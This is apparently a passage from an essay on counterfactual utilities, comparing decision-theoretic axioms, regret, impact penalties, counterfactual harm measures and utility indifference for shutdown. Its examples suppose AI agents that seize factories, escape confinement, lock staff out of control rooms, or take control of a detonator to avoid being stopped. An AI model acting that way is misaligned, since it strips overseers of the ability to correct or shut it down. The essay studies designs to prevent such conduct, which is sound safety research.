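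We can adapt one of their examples to the town. Suppose it can protect a street with a wall, which always works, or with sandbags, which work half the time. It scores the sandbags 1 if they work, and the wall 1 if the old pump, which it has already sold for scrap, would have failed. Otherwise the score is 0. If the pump would have worked a quarter of the time, the wall's expected score is 3/4 and the sandbags' is 1/2, so the town builds the wall. If the pump would have worked three-quarters of the time, the wall's expected score is 1/4, so the town buys sandbags.

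An agent with a fixed baseline won't cycle among its options, but its choices can depend on the baseline, as they did when the designer changed the default position of the cottages' gate.

### What the theorem leaves open

Consistency is easy to achieve, because ranking lotteries by the expected value of any function of the decision and the potential outcomes satisfies all four axioms. This is true even if the function gives a physician extra points whenever she kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Koch and colleagues accept this. They think a statistician's job is to find the best decision for a given utility function, and that choosing the function is up to the decision makers.

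The theorem also covers preferences that ordinary choices never reveal. The agent has to rank a launch in a town where the staff would have kept 20 homes dry against a launch in one where they would have kept 60. Such comparisons can be practical, as they were for the company with only one agent to offer. But Koch and colleagues show that if we only observe an agent's choices in one town, we can add any function of the potential outcomes to its utility without changing those choices. V1 and V1 − V0 differ by such a function, so they led to the same flood plan.

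### Regret and the Allais choices

Economists had come to counterfactual utilities earlier, through common choices that standard utilities can't explain. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. But most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pair of choices is a version of the Allais paradox.

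Let u be the utility of money, with u(0) = 0. The first choice implies that u(3000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4000). The second implies that 0.25 × u(3000) is less than 0.2 × u(4000), so u(3000) is less than 0.8 × u(4000). No utility function of money alone can satisfy both inequalities. The choices violate independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each lottery.

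Regret theory, which David Bell and the pair of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed separately in 1982, adds a term for how the chosen lottery turned out compared with the rejected one. Koch and colleagues use a formula of Bell's:

utility = money received + 1 − e^(−λr)

Here r is the money received minus what the other lottery would have paid, and λ sets the strength of the feeling. Doing better than the alternative adds at most 1 to utility, but the penalty for doing worse grows exponentially. With λ = 0.003, the penalty is about 19 for missing out on $1,000, about 8,100 for $3,000 and about 163,000 for $4,000.

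Suppose the lotteries pay out independently. In the first choice, the certain $3,000 scores about 2,985. The gamble scores about 1,580, because it carries a 20% chance of getting nothing when the chooser could have had $3,000. In the second choice, the chance of $4,000 scores about −820. The chance of $3,000 scores about −23,700, because it carries a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000. The formula therefore matches what most people chose, but it describes them poorly, because it assumes a chooser who finds missing out on $4,000 worse than losing $160,000.

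The explanation also fails if the lotteries are not independent. Bradley and Stefánsson use a version with 100 numbered tickets, and we can read this version as a single draw that determines what every lottery would have paid.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

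People tend to prefer L2 to L1, and L3 to L4. Yet tickets 35–100 pay the same within each pair, and on the other tickets L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Ticket by ticket, both pairs therefore offer the same chances of missing out on the same sums. Bell's formula can favour L2 and L4, or L1 and L3, but never the combination that people tend to choose.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain the regret differently. People who choose L1 and win nothing could have had £2,400 for certain, whereas those who choose L3 and win nothing can tell themselves that they would very probably have won nothing with L4 too. On their account, winning nothing with L1 is worse because the alternative was safe, whatever it would have paid on this particular ticket.

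### Adding counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory

To represent this preference, Bradley and Stefánsson extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns a desirability to every proposition. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. The main axiom, called averaging, is that if A and B can't both be true, then "A or B" is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse.

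Jeffrey's theory had no counterfactual propositions, and he expected that nobody would find a satisfactory way to add them. Bradley and Stefánsson add them by treating a proposition as a set of lists of worlds instead of a set of worlds. These sets combine through "and", "or" and "not" just as before, so a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory in 1966 still applies. Under some technical conditions, the theorem guarantees that preferences have a desirability function if they satisfy averaging and another axiom that connects preference with probability.

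The theory can now treat taking a risk and winning nothing as worse when the person could have chosen a certain win than when no certain win was available.

Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can also explain why a hospital with one kidney might toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. If the only outcomes are that Ann gets the kidney or that Bob does, the toss is worth the average of the two, so it can't be better than both. If each outcome is instead a list of worlds, covering both what happens and what would have happened, "Bob gets the kidney and Ann would have got it on tails" can be better than "Bob gets the kidney and would have got it on tails too." Tossing the coin can then be better than giving the kidney to either patient outright. Bradley and Stefánsson count this as an advantage over Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which explains the Allais choices but never ranks a lottery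 above all of its prizes.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave a well-known argument against such preferences. He reasoned that because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what we would get on tails should not "contaminate" our choice of what to get on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that expected utility theory relies on two separate assumptions. One is ethical actualism, on which counterfactual outcomes don't matter. The other is separability, on which the value of what would happen under one condition doesn't depend on what would happen under another. Someone could reject the first and accept the second by caring what Ann would have got on tails, but caring about this equally whatever happens on heads.

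They also argue that separability is too strong. They prove that it requires what would happen under one condition to be probabilistically independent of what would happen under another. But suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and I am about to open the left one. If I learn that I would win by opening the right one, I know that the left one is empty. The two counterfactuals are not independent, and it would be irrational to treat them as if they were.

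This argument is less damaging to expected utility theory than it looks. Bradley and Stefánsson's version of the theory has to hold for *every* way of dividing up the possibilities, including by my own choices. A defender of expected utility need not accept that requirement, and would normally treat the location of the prize as the uncertain condition and my choice of box as the action.

### Does redescription empty the axioms?

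Both defences describe outcomes in more detail, which raises the worry that any choice can pass the test with a suitable description. The patient who paid three pounds to go round the tuberculosis circle could say that every swap led to a new kind of outcome, in which case transitivity would never apply to her. Bradley and Stefánsson take this worry seriously and cite Broome as agreeing that some independent principle must limit what we can add to the descriptions.

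They reply that they add only one kind of proposition, counterfactuals, and that their reasons for doing so go beyond the two puzzles. They apply the axioms to preferences between all propositions, new and old, which rules out inventing a new label for each awkward choice.

Koch and colleagues' framework offers a second answer, because the axioms still exclude some rules with the longer outcomes. They exclude Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy for the guns, at least in the form that Koch and colleagues give it. Under this rule, the new treatment scores 0.5 if it gives a higher chance of survival than the old one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose everyone in population P would live on the new treatment and die on the old, and the reverse is true in population Q. Giving the new treatment scores 0.5 in P and 0 in Q, so the agent would rather give it to P.

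Independence requires the agent to also prefer a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of Q to Q for certain. But in that mixture, the new treatment gives a 40% chance of survival and the old one gives 60%. The new treatment scores 0, the same as in Q, so the agent is indifferent and violates the axiom.

Koch and colleagues have two further complaints about the remedy. First, the original rule covers only definite results and can be extended to probabilities in many ways, one of which agrees with the original whenever the results are certain but still gives −1/21 for the guns. Second, with two options, the version that gives the right answer picks the treatment with the higher chance of survival, as a standard utility would, so it drops "do no harm" entirely. The second complaint is a little unfair to Gelman and Mikhaeil, who average only over chance *within* each person and keep the asymmetry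 for differences *between* people, as with the snakebite.

The axioms still have some content, but they rule out little that we could observe. Menu-dependent choices between pairs of tuberculosis treatments could never violate transitivity, because each pair counts as a separate situation. An agent built to maximise the expected value of a counterfactual utility will satisfy the axioms automatically, whether or not the utility is sensible.

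### Which expected values we can know

An agent can have consistent preferences and still lack the information to act on them, since many counterfactual utilities depend on a pairing of outcomes that no trial reveals. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which ones escape the problem. They assume data as good as a randomised trial's, in which every kind of person has some chance of receiving each option. Such data always determine which of two policies has the higher expected utility, and by how much, if and only if the utility is additive. For two options, this means that it has the form

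ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + h(y₀, y₁)

The terms w₀ and w₁ each depend on the decision and on one potential outcome. The term h can combine the outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies.

The difference V1 − V0 is additive because each of its terms involves only one outcome. A penalty on losses alone is not additive, because it equals V0 − V1 when launch makes things worse and zero otherwise, so we need to know both outcomes at once. The 75-home plan, with its mild and severe winters, illustrates this. The last two columns give the probability of each pairing if the weather would have been the same without launch, and if it would have been independent.

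| Homes dry without launch | Homes dry with launch | Difference | Loss | Same weather | Independent weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | +5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 65 | +25 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 80 | 65 | −15 | 15 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 85 | +45 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The average difference is 15 homes in both columns. The average loss is 0 in the first, where the weather would have been the same, and 3.75 in the second, where it would have been independent. If the designer subtracts five times the loss from the difference, the plan is worth 15 in the first case and 15 − 18.75 = −3.75 in the second, so the town should launch only in the first. But no trial, even one in a thousand towns, could show which case the town is in, because each single outcome has a probability of one half in both.

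The score for switching guns also depends on whether the same people would die with each gun. If nobody who would die with one gun would also die with the other, switching scores −5/84. If everyone whom the new gun would kill would also have died with the old one, it scores +1/84, the same score Gelman and Mikhaeil get by treating survival as a probability. The death rates are 1/6 and 1/7 throughout, so the paradox comes from the assumption of independence as much as from the rule.

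One response is to calculate the range of possible values and plan for the worst, but the range often includes zero, as it does here. Another is to make stronger assumptions. Koch and Imai show that if the outcome is either success or failure, and the treatments affect everybody in the same direction, every counterfactual utility becomes additive. This is of little help to a physician who worries that the drug saves some patients and kills others, because the second assumption rules that out.

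Additive utilities also have a drawback. When there are two options, every additive utility ranks policies exactly as some standard utility would. Ordinary regret, the best available result minus the result obtained, is an example. The best available result doesn't depend on the decision, so it belongs in h and cancels. Nobody can measure the average regret, but the option that minimises it is the one with the best average result. The "do no harm" rule is additive only if killing a patient counts exactly as much as failing to save one, but the rule is meant to treat killing as worse. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, go further and argue that in uncontroversial settings, people who reason with counterfactuals and people who refuse to will always make the same decisions about harm.

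With three or more options, additive utilities can represent preferences that standard ones cannot. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee, and regrets detaining anyone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an offence lowers utility by 10, supervision by 1 and detention by 3, with a further 4 for each needless detention. Suppose also that detention prevents all offences and that 30% of arrestees would offend under supervision. Supervision then lowers utility by 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4 on average.

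If 60% of arrestees would have stayed out of trouble when released, detention has an expected loss of 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4, and the judge prefers supervision. If only 20% would have, detention has an expected loss of 3.8, and the judge prefers it. A standard utility function can't reproduce this switch, because supervision and detention each have the same results in both cases. An ordinary experiment can supply every number the judge needs, since it only has to measure how many people in each group offend.

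## Penalising the difference, low impact and harm

An agent that maximises V1 − V0 tries to make its launch matter as much as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein instead want an agent whose launch has little effect. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u is the task reward and R is a penalty, weighted by μ, that grows as the world departs from the one without the launch.

The worry is that very capable agents might pursue simple goals in terrible ways. An agent could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing her. A designer who forbade such plans one by one would have to think of them all. A general penalty on change also covers plans nobody thought of, provided that R registers them.

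### Why the task reward has a ceiling

If u has no upper limit, a big enough task reward can outweigh any penalty. Suppose u is the number of paperclips made and seizing the world's factories would carry a penalty of 1,000. An agent that could make a million more paperclips by seizing the factories would do so.

Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1. If doing nothing keeps R near zero, the agent can always score about 0 that way, so it will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a value of u close to 1 should be fairly easy to reach. If a low-impact plan gives the agent a u of 0.98, a more drastic plan can add at most 0.02 to u, so the agent will reject any that raises the penalty by more than that.

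### Coarse-grained worlds

Whatever the agent does, its launch moves some particles around, and the differences grow with time. Each fully described world also either contains a running agent or doesn't, so it has zero probability on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if they agree on a long list of variables, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures of R is the largest gap in any cell's probability:

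R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | not-X)|

The agent only needs to estimate probabilities for the variables, so nobody has to measure their values. The designer has to leave out any variable tied directly to the launch, such as the agent's own power consumption. The county's power consumption is acceptable if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

Suppose that the county's consumption next month is the only variable and that the flood agent has two plans.

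| County's power consumption | No launch | Quiet plan | Sweeping plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Normal | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Largest gap (R) | | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Suppose the quiet plan earns a task reward of 0.8 and the sweeping plan earns 1. With μ = 1, the quiet plan scores 0.78 and the sweeping plan 0.5, so the agent chooses the quiet one. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so R can't exceed 1 on this measure, and μ can't be too small if the penalty is to change the agent's choice. With μ = 0.3, the sweeping plan scores 0.85 and the quiet plan 0.794, so the agent chooses the sweeping one.

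A real list would have millions or billions of variables, so that the agent couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. But the largest gap is a poor measure when there are many cells. Suppose that without a launch the world is equally likely to end up in any of half a million cells, and that the agent makes it equally likely to end up in any of half a million others. No cell's probability changes by more than two in a million, so R is only 0.000002. Adding up the gaps would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula might work.

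### Importance and detectability

They also suggest measuring how much it would matter to know whether the launch happened. The designer takes a large set of facts about the world and a set of utility functions large enough to cover whatever people might care about. R is the biggest difference that X rather than not-X makes to the expected value of any of those utilities, given any selection of the facts.

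The measure conditions on facts because effects can cancel out on average. If launching an agent opens the gate above the cottages, the average number of dry cottages rises by only 1, but given that the storm came from the west, it rises by 11, so R is at least 11. However, the measure also penalises success. If the set includes the number of dry homes in the town, an agent that raises it from 60 to 90 is penalised for all 30.

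Another way to measure an agent's impact is by how easily its launch can be detected afterwards. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that examines a growing random sample of the data about the world some decades after the launch. They record the fraction of the data the reasoner needs before the expected evidence for or against a launch passes ten to one, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. A millionth of the data might be enough to detect an agent that had rebuilt the world, while detecting one that had changed little might take half of it.

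As written, R is this fraction, so it is larger for an agent that is harder to detect. To use it as a penalty, a designer would have to reverse it, for example by taking 1 − R. Detectability can also miss harm that looks ordinary. Suppose the town floods one winter in five without the agent, and the agent makes a flood certain. The flood is then only five times as likely with the launch as without it, which falls short of ten to one.

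Another option is to compare the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, without choosing any variables. A powerful agent would probably concentrate probability on a few outcomes that suit it. The standard measure of the distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work here because it becomes infinite when an event is certain under one distribution and impossible under the other, as the launch is. Other measures stay finite, but an agent might still find a way to rebuild the world for its task while giving the distribution the right shape.

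All of these measures depend on the agent's own probability estimates. An agent that can rewrite itself might therefore lower R by changing how it makes those estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an agent committed to low impact should want its later versions to share the commitment, but they don't find this fully reassuring.

### Cancelling its own side effects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that a large impact penalty would make an agent seek power. In his example, an agent's only task is to answer a mathematical question. The answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The agent foresees this, so it escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Under the formula, the agent scores higher by answering and then cleaning up than by staying silent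 or by answering without cleaning up, as long as the clean-up keeps R small.

One reply is that R compares probabilities, and a sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events occur, and the sneeze is one of them. The sneeze then reverses the outcome. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin landing heads, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze, so the agent has no change in probability to cancel.

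This deals with unpredictable effects, such as those of a sneeze, but not with effects that the agent can predict. Suppose the answer proves a theorem, and the agent can tell that the theorem will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Giving the answer would then have a high R, and withholding it may too. In a smaller example from Yudkowsky, the answer leads a researcher to break off a relationship, and the agent goes to extraordinary lengths to reunite the couple.

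Another reply is that u has a ceiling, so the agent will prefer to stay idle if a huge clean-up operation would itself carry a penalty above 1. This reply depends on the list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an agent in control of the world could set every variable to any value, and they intend the list to catch the agent before it gains that control. It isn't clear that any list would catch an agent much cleverer than the people who wrote the list.

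A more modest design penalises only what happens outside the agent's box during the next hour. After half an hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except a register that holds the answer, which they read after the hour ends. The agent has no reason to undo the answer's later effects. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure still added anything, since the short horizon, the limited output and the destruction of the computer seemed to provide all the safety. A defender of the design described it as a formal version of "stay in the box" and conceded that the agent could still choose a malicious answer. The side-effect objection is therefore strongest against the agents that would be most useful, those whose answers matter and who understand why they matter.

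### Low-impact agents in combination

Several agents can have a large impact together even if none of them has a large impact alone. Suppose a village floods only when two sluice gates are open at once, and a different agent controls each gate. If each agent expects the other gate to stay shut, it predicts that opening its own will have no effect, so neither agent's penalty includes the flood.

Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem but also propose a way to use it. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies two aiming coordinates. A single low-impact agent would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is a large impact. The designers therefore build two agents, Alice and Bob, and ask each for one coordinate. Alice's utility counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. The laser misses in all of those worlds, so supplying her coordinate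 has almost no impact in them. Bob's utility likewise counts only the worlds in which Alice is off. Both are almost certain to be on, so the laser hits. But if Alice tried to take over the world, she would incur the full penalty, because a takeover would have a large impact even with Bob off.

This works only if the agents can't observe each other. If Alice is a robot and sees Bob at work, she has to find some other explanation for what she sees, and her behaviour becomes hard to predict.

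Armstrong and Levinstein suggest handling accidental combinations by making the agents indifferent to each other's existence and outputs, though they call this a patch. It might stop agents from planning around one another, but it would not close the village's gates. A similar indifference also lets Alice and Bob have a joint effect.

### Getting useful work done

The obvious way to set μ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This works in the electricity example, where the agent stays idle while μ is above 40, follows the quiet plan while μ is between 40 and about 0.42, and switches to the sweeping plan below that.

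But suppose newspapers report everything the agent does, and the reports change how people use electricity. The quiet plan's R rises to 0.45, while the sweeping plan's stays at 0.5. The agent now does nothing while μ is above 2 and adopts the sweeping plan once μ drops below 2. No value of μ makes the quiet plan best. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this could easily happen, since news of anything such an agent did might affect economic policy or the development of AI.

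A designer can exempt the content of the agent's message from the penalty by comparing only worlds in which the same message appears, using a random device to produce it when the agent is off. This blocks other routes of influence, but the message itself may still be dangerous.

A narrower exception covers a success that could have happened by luck. Suppose the agent recommends one of a thousand shares, and a random draw picks one instead if the agent is off. If the recommended share outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds with that announcement. Without the agent, the announcement would come one time in a thousand, so these worlds are unusual but not bizarre. The agent can make the success more likely without penalty, as long as everything else looks as it would after a lucky guess.

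### Later distance measures

Later work measures what an agent *could* do instead of how the world looks. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner developed with others, replaces the states with a set of additional goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty for an action a as

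penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking a, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The designer divides this by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

Suppose that after doing nothing, the flood agent could score 10 on keeping the allotments dry and 5 on saving electricity. After shutting a gate, it could score 8 and 6. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3, because gains in ability count as well as losses. If this is divided by the baseline total of 15, the scaled penalty is 0.2. The goals don't have to be ones that anybody holds. The hope is that an action with large effects on many goals will usually have a large effect on the goal people do hold, so penalising effects on the chosen goals will also limit effects on that one.

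The original method doesn't include a rule for choosing the weight. Overman and Bayati raise the weight after failures and lower it after successes. They report failure rates close to their targets on a modified set of coding tasks and in a collection of games.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. But a penalty on harm does involve a judgement, because it counts only changes for the worse.

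### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a penalty of this kind. They choose a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment, and define the harm of the action actually taken as

h = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U_default is the utility the person would have had under the default action. E averages over what might have happened under that action, given everything we know about what did happen. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

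They illustrate this with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The risky drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both therefore have an 80% survival rate.

| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
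| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

For both drugs, benefit minus harm is 30%, which equals the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the drugs. They say doctors systematically prefer the mild one.

To capture this preference, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7. In general, the agent needs 1 + λ units of extra benefit to accept one extra unit of harm. The flood agent that refused to open its gate had a λ of 1, so this design can fail in the same way.

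The 10% harm figure depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Based on the survival rates alone, the harm from either drug could be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does.

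An assistant that maximises the investor's expected return multiplies her investment by 20. One that also penalises variance either changes the size of the investment or cancels it, depending on the size of the penalty. It never makes the trade that can't leave her worse off, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them.

An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower. With λ = 10, which seems cautious, Alice could lose $2,000 when she would otherwise have lost $100.

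### Objectives that use only actual outcomes

For these two drugs, a designer could avoid counterfactuals by giving deaths on the risky drug a lower score. Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works in every case.

They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. They call a standard utility a factual objective. The theorem assumes that there are at least two alternatives to the default action, and that the person's ranking of all these actions depends on how they turn out. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions affect outcomes after which an agent maximising the objective can choose a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't prevent this.

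An example with two towns shows how the proof works. In each town, drugs A and B both have an 80% survival rate. In Northtown, everyone who dies on drug A would also have died without treatment, while half of those who die on drug B would have lived without it. In Southtown, the drugs' effects are swapped. A factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both towns because the survival rates are the same. If it ranks A higher, it selects the more harmful drug in Southtown, and if it ranks B higher, it selects the more harmful drug in Northtown. If it ranks them equally, it permits the more harmful drug in both towns.

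This result shows only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. The towns are also a problem for an agent that penalises harm, because no trial could tell them apart. Koch and Imai give the reasons in their discussion of non-additive utilities. The agent needs information about how each kind of patient would respond to each option, and Richens and colleagues assume for these results that it has the correct causal model.

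### The drug-dose experiment

They also tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model from a published meta-analysis of randomised trials. In the model, symptoms improve more as the daily dose rises, up to a point, and then the improvement shrinks. The strength of the response varies at random. The default is a dose of zero, so a patient is harmed if their symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug.

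The dose with the highest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Harm falls steeply just below 19.3 mg. One lower dose halves the expected harm and reduces the average improvement by only 0.2%. A dose of about 16.3 mg, which we calculated from the model's parameters, removes 90% of the harm and reduces the average improvement by 2%.

This harm is small to begin with, which the percentages obscure. With the same parameters, a dose of 19.3 mg improves symptoms by an average of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 of a point. This is why lowering the dose by 2 mg takes a λ of 100. The model also leaves out side effects, which are presumably one of the main reasons a doctor would prefer a lower dose.

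Penalising variance would also lead to lower doses here, because the response varies more at higher doses. Richens and colleagues changed the model so that outcomes varied most in untreated patients and less as the dose rose. In that model, the dose that maximised average improvement was more effective and less harmful than the dose chosen under the variance penalty.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default utility

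Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if

- the person's utility is below the default, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues define causation in a way that lets us hold some facts at their actual values while we change the action. This matters in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so if we only compare the outcomes with and without the heart attack, it did no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. If we then remove the heart attack, he lives,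 so the heart attack harmed him, provided that the default is being alive.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by counting only some of the routes from an action to its outcome. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. The total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost his property anyway. Alice's *direct* harm ignores the effect of her theft on Eve. If Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still done nothing, Bob would have kept his property, so the direct harm is the whole loss.

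Beckers and colleagues object that the choice of routes gives the analyst too much freedom to get whatever answer seems right. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition makes it too easy to classify an act as harmful, because it lets us hold fixed any facts that produce that result. Suppose a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. A sharpshooter on the left bank would have shot the soldier during a rescue, and one on the right bank shoots him because there is no rescue, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the left-bank sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so under the rival definition the officer harmed him.

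Both objections have some force. Richens and colleagues themselves describe two cases with the same causal model but opposite intuitive answers. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, somebody shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. They conclude that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't by counting only the direct causal route in the first case and all the routes in the second. The causal model can't determine which routes to count, because it is the same in both cases.

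The list of alternatives matters too. In a case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car can't stop in time to avoid a collision, so it swerves into a fence and injures the driver. He would have been hurt much more if the car had done nothing. The manufacturer considers only these two options, so it can say that the car harmed him to prevent something worse. The driver says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the fence and the collision. If we believe him and add alerting the driver to the options, the manufacturer's defence fails.

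### How much the default decides

Failing to benefit someone is usually different from harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that Batman harmed him, which seems wrong.

Both accounts avoid this by choosing a suitable default. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is not giving the clubs, and an action can't be harmful compared with itself. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is what Robin has without the clubs, and he hasn't fallen below it. If Robin had paid for the clubs in advance, or if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season, the default under both accounts would be for him to have them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that getting no tip plausibly harms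 a waiter in the United States, but doesn't in a country where nobody expects one.

Each kind of default has awkward cases. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the guidelines set the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that we should use "no treatment" here. The reply is fair, but it means we need some idea of the right answer before we can choose the default.

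Harm is hard to measure against a default utility when someone reimburses the victim of a theft. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money by hacking his credit card, and Eve gives him the same amount. If the default is the $1 he started with, he never ends up below it, so Alice counts as having done no harm. To count the whole theft as harm, the default would have to rise with the amount she stole.

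The choice between the two accounts also changes the numbers. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm as

harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − actual utility)

and use whichever alternative gives the highest figure. On this measure, the mild drug harms 16% of patients and the risky one 20%, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues. The mild drug now causes harm because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on the risky drug. Richens and colleagues object that we normally judge a medicine's harm against no treatment, and not against the best treatment for each patient.

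Even with a single measure, changing the default can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can take medication that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that cures her completely 99% of the time (utility 1) and otherwise kills her (utility 0). If the default utility is 1, the medication has an expected harm of 0.5 and the operation 0.01, so a doctor who minimises harm will operate. If she has been on the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication has a harm of 0 and the operation 0.005, so the same doctor will not operate.

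The flood agent's designer would face the same choice. In a severe winter, the 75-home plan keeps 65 homes dry. The staff would have kept 40 dry by hand, and the 90-home plan would have kept 85 dry. If the default action is to leave the pumps to the staff, the agent does no harm. If the default is the 90-home plan, the harm is 20 homes. If the designer instead uses a default utility of 80, the number of homes that stayed dry last winter, the harm is 15 homes.

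## Paying an agent what it would otherwise have got

Utility indifference uses the baseline to set a payment. Suppose that staying in charge during a storm is worth 10 to the flood agent, and that a stop by the town's staff is worth 4. If the probability of a stop is p, the agent expects

10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p

At p = 0.5, the agent's expected utility is 7, so it would give up as much as 3 to rule out a stop, perhaps by locking the staff out of the control room. If the designer adds 6 whenever the staff stop the agent, its expected utility is 10(1 − p) + (4 + 6)p = 10 for any p, so it gains nothing by locking them out. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) works out the general form of this adjustment.

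### The correction and its proof

Armstrong imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. But if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

Giving destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion would produce this indifference, but a designer who knew how much the AI valued rebellion could just set that value to zero. The correction doesn't require this knowledge, because it uses the AI's own expectations. *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design* justifies designs of this kind on the grounds that "define counterfactuals" should be an easier problem than "define human happiness".

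Let u be the original utility function, and let a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to that event. Among these, U(stop) is the average of u where the event triggers a stop, and U(no stop) is the average where it doesn't. The corrected utility v is

- u, if there is no stop
- u − U(stop) + U(no stop), if there is a stop

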